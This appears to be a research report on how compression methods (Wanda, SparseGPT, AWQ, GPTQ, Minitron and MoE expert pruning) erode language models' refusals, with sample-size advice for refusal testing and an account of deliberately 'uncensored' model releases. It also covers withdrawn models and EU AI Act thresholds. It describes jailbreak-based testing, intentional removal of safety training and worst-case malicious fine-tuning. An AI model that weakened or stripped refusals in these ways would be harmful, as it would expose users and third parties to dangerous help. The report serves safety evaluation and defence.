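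| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | Llama 3.1 8B: fairness | Qwen2.5 7B: safety | Qwen2.5 7B: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half zeroed | 101 | 85 | 77 | 58 |
| Wanda, two in every four zeroed | 96 | 94 | 89 | 75 |
| SparseGPT, half zeroed | 101 | 71 | 78 | 67 |
| SparseGPT, two in every four zeroed | 99 | 90 | 92 | 58 |
| 8-bit (SmoothQuant) | 102 | 70 | 96 | 67 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 98 | 68 | 93 | 103 |
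| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 84 | 77 | 87 | 72 |
| Minitron, half the layers cut | 86 | 69 | – | – |
| Minitron, layers narrowed | 84 | 75 | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | 72 | 124 |

The Low-Rank Clone method also shrinks a model and then distils the original into it. The resulting models lost a good deal of safety, as the Minitron models did, so distillation did not reliably restore refusals.

Pruning with the Wanda method left Llama's safety score unchanged but cut Qwen's by almost a quarter. Yet Llama lost much more of its ability in mathematics. Its score on GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, while Qwen's fell only from 86.7% to 75.8%. For these two models, the drop in mathematics was therefore a poor guide to which had become less safe.

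Among the pruned Qwen models, the more badly damaged ones also look safer. When Wanda zeroed two weights in every four, Qwen kept 89% of its safety score, compared with 77% under the looser pattern, but less than half of its GSM8K score. One possible reason is that a model too damaged to solve school maths problems is also less able to write usable harmful instructions. The combined safety score cannot confirm this because it does not separate refusals from failed attempts to help.

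Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, warn that toxicity scores can mislead in the same way. In their experiments, toxicity rose as they pruned more of a model, then fell at the heaviest settings. They suggest that the fall may reflect flatter, less coherent language instead of better behaviour. Hyeon and Do saw expert-compressed models repeat themselves, stop too early and lose coherence, all of which could lower a toxicity score.

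### Quantization

Eight-bit quantization changed refusals the least in both studies of dense models. In all six of Li and colleagues' models, fewer answers switched at eight bits than at four. The eight-bit versions kept the highest safety scores in von Rad and colleagues' table, although their fairness scores fell by about a third.

Results at four bits depend on the method. AWQ and GPTQ produce files of the same size, but AWQ kept 98% and 93% of the two models' safety scores, while GPTQ kept 84% and 87%. But GPTQ does not always weaken refusals. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested Alibaba's own 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE under the jailbreak, and its rate of harmful answers was 8.5 points lower than the original's. This happened even though the quantized model had lost more accuracy than the one running fewer experts.

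English tests may also miss problems in other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization harmed fairness and safety across several languages. Dynamic methods, which set the scale for rounding intermediate values while the model runs, were more stable than static methods, which set it in advance.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a harsher form of 4-bit quantization that rounds the model's intermediate values as well as its weights. The best existing method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safe behaviour, from 62.6% to 57.5%. Before chat training, the model scored 50.3%, so quantization undid about two fifths of the improvement from chat training.

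Wee and colleagues' results give only limited support to their claim that perplexity is a misleading guide to safety. Among the four strongest existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, lower perplexity always went with higher SafetyBench accuracy. SafetyBench is also a multiple-choice test, and a model can choose the safest option on a list but still comply with a harmful request.

### Attempts to preserve refusals

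Wee and colleagues' remedy changes what the quantization software tries to achieve. Ordinary methods make the quantized model's outputs resemble those of the original chat model. The new method also pushes them away from the version before chat training:

loss = D(chat, quantized) − 0.75 × D(pre-chat, quantized)

D measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The first term uses the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities. The second uses the 500 whose probabilities chat training changed most, because learned refusals should show up there. The software adjusts the model to minimise the loss before rounding its weights.

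The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's SafetyBench accuracy from 57.5% to 60.1%, but Qwen2 7B's only from 66.5% to 66.8%. For Llama 2 7B, it took 26 minutes on one chip instead of 22. It needs no safety data, but it needs the pre-chat version of the model, which some developers do not publish.

Other methods repair a model or protect parts of it. Q-resafe patches an already quantized model to restore its refusals. Wee and colleagues, who developed a competing method, object that Q-resafe needs specially chosen data and works only with software that quantizes just the weights and keeps some of them at higher precision. Q-realign repairs the model as part of quantization. *Critical Weight Protection* takes the simpler approach of preserving the weights that matter most for fairness and safety.

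Patel and colleagues developed a safer form of pruning that works while the model runs. For each batch of prompts, the software runs a small sample through a few layers and compares the activity with records from harmless and harmful prompts. If the activity looks more like the harmful records, the software keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, assuming they help the model refuse. It then skips the least important of the remaining channels.

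With 30% of channels skipped, Llama 2 7B failed to refuse 25.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 31.3% under the same kind of pruning without the protection. For Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 9.2% and 16.9%. The paper's text gives different numbers for Llama, 21.6% and 35.3%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The method cannot make a download smaller, because a channel skipped for one prompt may be needed for the next.

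Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' solution, SafeStart, runs all the chosen experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. On the three models where harmful answers had risen by 6.6 to 18.4 points, the change shrank to between −0.6 and +1.3 points. SafeStart kept at least 85% of the speed gain when the chip handled 8 or 32 requests at a time. A group that has deleted experts cannot use SafeStart because it no longer has the full set to run. It can instead choose different experts or retrain the pruned model.

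Pruning does not always make a model less safe. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) proposed pruning chat models to make them more resistant to jailbreaks without further training. Moonlight and Qwen3-30B also gave fewer harmful answers, which shows that using less of a model can make it more cautious. A group that sees such an improvement should check that the model still writes coherently and answers harmless requests, because a broken model can also give fewer harmful answers.

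### How many prompts a test needs

Small tests can easily miss a change that matters. Suppose that the original model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests and the compressed one to 4%. A group wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each model gets its own independent set of prompts, the number needed for each is roughly

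n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two results, and the denominator is the square of the difference the group wants to detect.

A test with 300 prompts per model would detect a doubling of harmful answers, from 2% to 4%, only about 30% of the time. The standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) is about 1.4 percentage points, so the two-point rise is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level.

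Large changes can be detected with far fewer prompts. By the same formula, about 110 per model would be enough for a rise like Qwen1.5-MoE's, from 46.6% to 65.0%. This is a good reason to include a jailbreak, since plain requests may produce too few harmful answers to compare.

On 100 prompts, Gemma 2 2B lost no refusals with 10% of its weights removed, which by the same formula is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 3%. With 20% removed, it lost two refusals, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

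Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the test then depends only on the answers that change. If 2.5% of answers turned harmful and 0.5% turned safe, the overall rise would still be two percentage points, but about 590 prompts would be enough. This advantage disappears if the two models give harmful answers to largely different requests.

The prompts in a safety test also need to make different requests, because ten rewordings of one question about phishing mostly test the same refusal. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues presented 472 requests in three forms each, so their 1,416 prompts are not 1,416 independent pieces of evidence.

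An unchanged model can give different answers when the chip processes its prompts in a different order. The researchers reran each original model several times and found that the share of harmful answers moved by as much as 2.75 percentage points. A group that ran the original only once could mistake this variation for an effect of compression.

### What a releasing group could afford

No compression method in these studies was safe enough to use without a refusal test. Eight-bit quantization comes closest, but even then Phi-3.5-mini lost eight refusals out of 100. Model size did not reliably predict how much behaviour changed after compression. Llama 3.1 8B changed less than Llama 3.2 1B, but Gemma 2 2B changed less than Mistral 7B. The studies also provide little evidence about models as large as MiniMax-M2 or Kimi K3.

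Safety testing takes little compute compared with the rest of the work. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues needed only minutes on a single chip to generate and judge answers to 1,416 prompts. Running 1,140 prompts through both the original and the compressed model, with up to 512 tokens per answer, would produce at most 1.2 million tokens. The REAP group used up to 200 million tokens of calibration text for its two largest models. Reading text takes less compute than generating it, but a group that can run a model of that size through hundreds of software problems also has enough compute for a refusal test.

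A reasonable test for most groups would include:

- about 1,140 different harmful requests, given to both models with the same settings, both plainly and inside at least one published jailbreak;
- a few hundred harmless requests that sound dangerous;
- some requests in every language that the model card says the model supports;
- a second run of the original model, to measure random variation;
- an automated judge that also scores coherence, with people checking at least 200 answers, including those where the two models differ.

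The human check would take the most time, so a group with little money could start with the answers that changed. If 3% of 1,140 answers changed, a person would need to read about 34 pairs for each form of the prompts.

A group can report in the model card how many refusals the compressed model lost and gained, along with the judge, the prompts and the original model's results. It does not have to publish the models' answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues plan to release their labels and prompt identifiers, but will share the raw answers only with researchers who ask, because many contain harmful instructions.

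## Releases that could not be recalled and models changed on purpose

A publisher that discovers a safety problem after uploading a model can delete its own files, but not the copies other people have made. Microsoft faced this problem in April 2024, when it withdrew a language model within hours of releasing it. Other developers deliberately change what a model refuses, and compression helps people run these versions on ordinary computers.

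### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team in Beijing released WizardLM-2, a family of chat models. The largest, with 141 billion parameters, was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

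Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the team's apology of 16 April. The team wrote that it did not know the new release process well and had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing, which it was completing quickly. By then Microsoft had removed the model from GitHub and Hugging Face.

Several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment. One of these copies, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* on Hugging Face, was still online in July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, and its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

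Compression made the withdrawn model available to people who could not run Microsoft's original files. The largest WizardLM-2 takes up 282 GB at two bytes per weight. MaziyarPanahi published quantized versions with between two and eight bits per weight in *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*. A four-bit version needs about 71 GB plus some space for scaling factors.

Microsoft also had little legal basis to demand that the copies be taken down. The re-uploaded model card lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which irrevocably grants copyright permission to anyone who follows its conditions. Microsoft might have argued that the team had no authority to license a model the board had not approved, but it would have had to make that case against each person who held a copy.

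### Was the withdrawn model toxic?

OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had started offering WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available under another name and asked Vijil, a testing company, to check it for toxic language. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* gives an average pass rate of 98.33% over nine categories of prompts, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model that WizardLM-2 came from.

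OctoAI also gives 92.93% for an older Mistral chat model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which would make WizardLM-2 look clearly better. That figure seems to be a mistake, because the older model's nine category scores average 98.5%. On this evidence, WizardLM-2 produced much less toxic text than its base model and about as little as an ordinary chat model of the time.

The result is reassuring only about offensive language. Vijil did not report whether the model would give dangerous instructions. WizardLM-2 failed two of the 50 prompts designed to attack it, while the other two models failed none, but 50 is too few to tell whether that difference was real. OctoAI also had a commercial interest in a good result because it was selling access to the model.

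### What withdrawal achieves

Microsoft deleted the files and so stopped distributing a model it had not approved. Companies that accept software only from its original publisher could no longer get WizardLM-2, and everyone else had to trust a stranger's copy. Withdrawal can also limit damage when few people have downloaded a model. The half-zeroed Llama of June 2026 was downloaded 22 times in a month, so if its publisher had deleted it within hours, there might have been no copies left.

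Publicly withdrawing a popular model can attract people to it. OctoAI noticed a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that WizardLM-2 must be toxic. The original publisher also loses its means of warning users. The model card on alpindale's copy repeats Microsoft's description and benchmark claims but does not mention the missed test. If Microsoft had found and fixed a fault, people using the copies would not have received the fixed version automatically.

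### DeepSeek R1 Slim

DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoids questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan or gives official answers to them. In November 2025 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing announced a smaller version, called DeepSeek R1 Slim, without these political restrictions.

Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) claims a reduction of more than 300 billion parameters. *Quantum physicists have shrunk and "de-censored" DeepSeek R1* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) puts the reduction at 55%, which would leave about 300 billion parameters. DeepSeek normally stores R1 at one byte per weight, so the model would shrink from about 670 GB to 300 GB and still need a server. Multiverse's compression method uses tensor networks, which replace a large matrix of weights with several smaller ones that together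 give nearly the same result. The company then trained the smaller model further to recover its accuracy.

Multiverse says that R1 Slim maintains accuracy "on all deep reasoning tasks", but its tests only weakly support this. It reports minimal losses on six named benchmarks. Five of these use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and the sixth, GSM8K, consists of grade-school mathematics. Lasby and colleagues' results for REAP show that a model can keep its multiple-choice scores while losing the ability to write code.

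To test the political changes, Multiverse put about 25 questions on restricted subjects to both versions of the model and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to rate how censored each answer was, according to MIT Technology Review. Multiverse reported that the changed model answered factually, much as Western models do. Even if none of the 25 answers were censored, the true censorship rate on such questions could still be as high as about 11%.

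The magazine also asked two outside researchers. Maxwell Venetos, an AI engineer at Citrine Informatics, thought the compression method interesting because large models are hard to shrink without losing performance. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, doubted the claim about censorship. He argued that Chinese censorship affects every stage of a model's development, including the choice of training data, so a small set of questions cannot show that the censorship has been removed. A model might discuss Tiananmen Square frankly when asked but still lack information about it that was left out of the training data.

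Multiverse also claims that it left R1's safety systems unchanged, but its announcement includes no test of harmful requests. The six benchmarks and the political questions it reports would not show whether the model had started to help with phishing emails, for example. The company has set up an ethics and safety committee with internal and external members, and it promises that independent reviewers can reproduce every step.

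Outsiders cannot count R1 Slim's parameters or compare its weights with DeepSeek's, because Multiverse Computing did not publish the weights. In May 2026 the company listed four models on its Hugging Face page, and R1 Slim was not among them. It offered R1 Slim through its own online service and Amazon's AWS Marketplace, and people with access to the service can ask the model questions. Because Multiverse kept the weights private, it can still correct or withdraw the model, which Microsoft could not do with WizardLM-2.

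Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announced versions of two more Chinese models without their political restrictions, again available through the company's own service or private installation. The company evaluated them with an internal benchmark that mixed jailbreaks, sensitive questions and Chinese political questions. In September it also removed political refusals from its largest coding model, according to its *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*.

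Multiverse describes its models as "uncensored, not jailbroken". Many other publishers use "uncensored" for a model that will answer almost anything, including requests for help with a crime. One of the four models on Multiverse's Hugging Face page has "Uncensored" in its name, so a search for that word would list it beside models with a very different purpose.

### A compressed model with public weights

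Multiverse took a different approach with gpt-oss-120b, a 117-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. Multiverse cut it to 60 billion parameters, named the result HyperNova, and put it on Hugging Face in February 2026 for anyone to download (Multiverse Computing, 2026). An improved version followed in May. HyperNova has the same Apache 2.0 licence as the original.

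At the February launch, Multiverse Computing claimed that its technology can shrink models by up to 95% while keeping "precision within a 2-3% margin". The scores in the May version's model card, *HyperNova 60B 2605*, contradict this claim for the February model. The table shows seven of the eleven tests, with scores in per cent.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | HyperNova, February | HyperNova, May |
|---|---|---|---|
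| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.6 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.5 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 93.7 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 62.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| Aider (editing code) | 43.6 | 26.2 | 34.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 24.2 | 12.1 | 15.9 |
| τ²-bench, telecom (customer service) | 63.7 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

The February model was more than three points below the original on all eleven tests. The May model, with the same number of parameters as the February one, came within three points of the original or beat it on five. A third round of work in August produced a version that beat the original on seven of nine tests, according to a Decrypt article cited by 林 (2026) in *AI 模型參數減半更智慧 Multiverse Computing 新技術提升效能*. Deleting half of a model is therefore quick compared with repairing it, and the usefulness of the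 result depends largely on how well it is repaired.

Public files also let people check size claims. The May card gives 121.54 GB for the original's weights and 31.81 GB for HyperNova's, which would be a saving of almost three quarters. A later version of the card, which the hosting company FriendliAI displays, gives 65 GB and 32 GB, a saving of about half. The 61 GB in the February announcement is probably the same 65 GB counted in units of 2^30 bytes.

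The May card contained no safety results, but Multiverse added two refusal tests and two bias tests in the later version. One refusal test has 313 forbidden requests, and the other has 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe. This is more than Cerebras included on its REAP cards. But Multiverse ran each refusal test only once, and neither has enough requests to detect a small change reliably.

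### How many modified models circulate

Two studies have counted models whose makers weakened their safety training on purpose. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025, or about 0.4% of the models on the site. Together they had at least 43 million downloads, compared with 38 million for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One person or program may download a model many times, so the number of users is unknown.

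Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. The comparison is rough because the five ordinary models did not include the originals of all 20 modified ones, but the gap is far larger than most changes researchers have measured after compression alone. Quantization did not restore refusals, since the second most compliant model was a five-bit version.

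To study how such models spread, the security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original modified models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its report, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), also found 8,164 compressed repackagings of them, nearly all quantized, an average of 2.4 for each original. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackagings. One of these accounts has more than 26,000 models, of which modified models are a small part.

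One producer raises the average. Its 192 models led to about 1,800 repackagings, or more than nine each, while the other originals had about 1.9 each. The average also doesn't show how many originals have no copy, which matters most for whether a deletion would work.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability, because repackaged copies remain in other accounts, in other formats and on other websites. Its example is one of the three large accounts, whose 936 repackagings disappeared from Hugging Face after the count. 10a Labs says copies of these models persist elsewhere, but it does not say how many of the 936 it could still find. Acting against a few large repackagers might reduce supply more than acting against over a thousand separate producers, but it would also affect the ordinary models that those repackagers convert.

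Producers of modified models published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a new tool had made the work easier. Hugging Face listed about 600 models of one modified type in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

Both studies relied on names, descriptions and other labels that publishers write themselves. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also appears on harmless models. 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results and did not check its decisions against human judgements. Both teams counted repositories, so the same weights may have been counted more than once.

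Quantized models are common in these collections but account for a smaller share of use than of repositories. In Sokhansanj's data, 47.5% of the repositories he could classify had a quantization label, but they received only 10.1% of the downloads. 10a Labs found a different sign that packaging matters. Of 1,643 GitHub programs that used or recommended modified models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a tool that installs quantized models with one command, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs judged a quarter of the programs to be openly malicious. Neither study counted pruned models separately.

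### Does a compressed release add risk?

People who worry about compressed models point out that someone can run a model at home without a company approving or recording its use. The usual reply is that the original model is already public and anyone with modest skill can compress it, so one more compressed copy makes little difference.

The memory figures support the worry. The last column of this table allows some extra memory for running the model.

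| Model | As released (GB) | Compressed (GB) | A machine that could run the compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 5.8 | Laptop with an 8 GB graphics chip |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 | 32 | Workstation with a 48 GB graphics card |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 282 | About 71 | Desktop with 96 GB of shared memory |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 | 87 | Desktop with 128 GB of shared memory |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 | 181 | Desktop with 192 GB of shared memory |

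The smaller versions do not match the originals. The 181 GB Kimi K3 keeps fewer than a fifth of its experts, and HyperNova scored a third lower than its original on command-line tasks. A criminal with money can rent a server for a few hours and run the full model. Compression is therefore most useful to people who cannot afford a server or who want to avoid leaving records with a hosting company.

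The reply is strongest for simple quantization and weakest for models that need long repairs. Wanda and REAP are also easy to run. But repairing a model by distillation, as NVIDIA did for Minitron, takes days on a large cluster, and Multiverse worked on HyperNova for months. Few individuals could repeat that work. Calibrating a very large model also requires a machine that can run the original, which most users of the compressed version lack.

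Only one person needs to be able to compress a model, because everyone else can download the result. One of the large repackagers that 10a Labs studied even takes requests from the public. If a group quantizes a popular model, someone else would probably have done the same within days. The group makes more of a difference when it produces the first good small version of a model that was previously too large for most people to run.

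The stakes of a release depend on what the original model can do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones on 3 December. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity. Neither estimate covers compressed versions, which would usually be further behind. But with gaps this short, a new capability reaches open weights within months, and a group that compresses those weights helps decide how many people can use it.

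Attackers already use open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agency did not single out compressed models, so its report does not show whether compression contributed to the rise.

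Accidental loss of refusals probably adds little to what a determined attacker can do, because thousands of models with deliberately weakened safeguards are easy to find. It matters more to a company that installs a pruned model for its customers and assumes it still refuses the requests the original refused.

### Can the original developer test for derivatives in advance?

OpenAI tried to anticipate harmful changes before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it on hacking exercises for cybersecurity.

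The altered model scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be under its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology it did only slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI used these findings in its decision to publish the weights.

Such a study can cover many derivatives at once. If the most dangerous version that a skilled team can build is below a threshold, a version with half its weights removed will usually be below it too. There can be exceptions because compression often comes with new training, which can make a smaller derivative do better than its original on some tasks. HyperNova, for example, scored six points higher than gpt-oss-120b on LiveCodeBench in May 2026. Outsiders may also have better data or methods a year later than OpenAI's team had in 2025.

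The study also measured what a changed gpt-oss could do, but not how the risk would grow if more people could run the model because it needed half the memory. It could not predict whether a particular compressed version would refuse fewer requests, because that depends on the compression method and the calibration texts. The original developer can estimate an upper limit on the danger before release, but a group that releases a compressed version still has to test the model it has made.

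### What open compressed models are good for

Most people who want a smaller model, like Multiverse's customers, want to spend less on hardware. On one type of chip, HyperNova produced 5,210 tokens per second for 128 users at once, compared with 3,821 for the original. A university laboratory with a single workstation may be able to study a large model only if it can use a compressed checkpoint.

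A hospital or newspaper may be unable to send confidential documents to an outside company, but it can process them on its own machines with a small enough model. A local model also works without an internet connection and does not change unless its owner changes it, so a researcher can repeat an experiment years later.

Open weights also help outsiders catch mistakes. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, Vijil could test it because OctoAI still had the files. Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the eleven tests listed on HyperNova's model card or measure the model's refusals. People who doubt the claims for R1 Slim, however, have to rely on a service that Multiverse can change or close.

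Groups can keep much of this benefit and reduce the risk of an irreversible mistake by testing a model before they publish it. They can first let a few outside testers use it through an online service or a private repository, then upload the weights publicly once the results are in. Microsoft's rules required a test before release, and following them might have delayed WizardLM-2 by only a few days.

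## When a compressor becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. Uploading weights to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as putting them on the market. A group that publishes a pruned model there could therefore be a provider, unless the pruned model still legally counts as the original developer's.

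### What a provider has to do

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10^23, so even a model that fits on a laptop can qualify.

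Each provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Act requires safety evaluations only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Kimi-K2, the largest model in the REAP paper, has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold, although the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

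Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties on the list, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions, and it never covers a model with systemic risk. Providers also lose the exemption if they make money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use.

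A pruned Llama probably fails this test, because Meta requires the largest companies to get separate permission. Gating can also disqualify a model, because the Commission treats collecting personal data in return for access as making money, unless the provider collects it strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. A company that gated its compressed model and passed the email addresses to its sales staff would lose the exemption.

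The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A university could not safely rely on this exemption for a checkpoint that any company may download and put into a product.

### The one-third test

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, an indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

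Developers often keep secret how much computation they used for training. If a modifier does not know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this threshold as a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A group that pruned and distilled a model would have to describe its method and its own training texts, but not reconstruct the original developer's data. This limit is harder to apply to a model with systemic risk, because nobody can evaluate a deletion separately from the remaining model.

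The one-third test does not apply to developers who modify their own models. Under the guidelines, further work by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so NVIDIA could not avoid responsibility for a pruned Nemotron by showing that the pruning used little compute.

The test still applies after a large revision of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems, adds prohibited uses and expands the AI Office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). DLA Piper lists the rules for general-purpose models among the parts that stay in place. The one-third figure appears only in the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

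The AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and punish providers on 2 August 2026, as FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, told its members. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### REAP is far below the threshold

Running text through a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the software also has to work out how to change each weight. Lasby and colleagues used at most 200 million tokens to calibrate REAP on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 35 billion active parameters, so the calibration took at most

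2 × 35 billion × 200 million = 1.4 × 10^19 operations

Alibaba reported 7.5 trillion tokens of pretraining for Qwen3-Coder, which gives

6 × 35 billion × 7.5 trillion = 1.6 × 10^24 operations

A third of this is about 5.3 × 10^23, roughly 37,000 times the compute REAP used. Alibaba's later training of the model would raise the threshold.

The exact token count hardly matters. To cross the line by calibration alone, a group would need

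2 × parameters × calibration tokens > ⅓ × 6 × parameters × training tokens

Both sides contain two operations per parameter, which cancel, so the group would exceed the threshold only by calibrating on more text than the developer used for training. That would defeat the purpose of a method meant to need little compute. REAP would also fall below the fixed threshold, since a third of 10^23 operations is still about 2,400 times the compute used for its calibration. Calibration is also arguably not training at all, because it changes no weights.

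### Minitron comes closer

Distillation costs much more, because both models process every token and the smaller one also learns from it. For the narrowed Llama 3.1 8B, with 4.5 billion parameters left and 94 billion tokens of distillation, the main costs were:

- training the student: 6 × 4.5 billion × 94 billion = 2.5 × 10^21;
- running the teacher: 2 × 8 billion × 94 billion = 1.5 × 10^21;
- fine-tuning the teacher beforehand on about 100 billion tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 4.8 × 10^21.

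The total is 8.8 × 10^21 operations. Meta's training run took 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so NVIDIA used about 1.2% as much computation as Meta. NVIDIA would have had to distil on more than five trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

The result is less comfortable for NVIDIA's other pruned model, which was made from Mistral NeMo 12B. Mistral has not published how many tokens it trained that model on, so an outside group repeating NVIDIA's work might have to use the fixed figure. By the same method, preparing the teacher and distilling on 380 billion tokens take about 3.6 × 10^22 operations.

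| Work | Operations used | Threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP on Qwen3-Coder-480B | 1.4 × 10^19 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 0.003% |
| Pruned Llama, distillation only | 4.0 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.7% |
| Pruned Llama, with teacher preparation | 8.8 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.7% |
| Pruned Mistral NeMo, fixed figure | 3.6 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 107% |

The outside group would be just over the fixed threshold if it counted the computation used to prepare the teacher, and under it otherwise. But if Mistral used more than about 1.5 trillion tokens, which is likely for a model of that size and date, the same work would take less than a third of the original model's training computation. The group would do best to document an estimate of Mistral's training computation, since the fixed threshold applies only when no estimate is possible. NVIDIA helped to build Mistral NeMo and presumably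 knows how much computation its training took.

These calculations are illustrative, because NVIDIA published both models a year before the duties began to apply in August 2025, but they show how much the Commission relaxed the rule before adopting it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* puts the threshold in the 2025 draft at a fixed 3 × 10^21 operations, whatever the size of the original model. Distilling the pruned Llama would have exceeded that threshold. REAP would still have used less than 1/200 of it.

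### Safety can change below the threshold

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the model's refusals. Wanda can prune a small model in under a minute, yet pruning with it cut Qwen2.5 7B's safety score by almost a quarter in von Rad and colleagues' tests.

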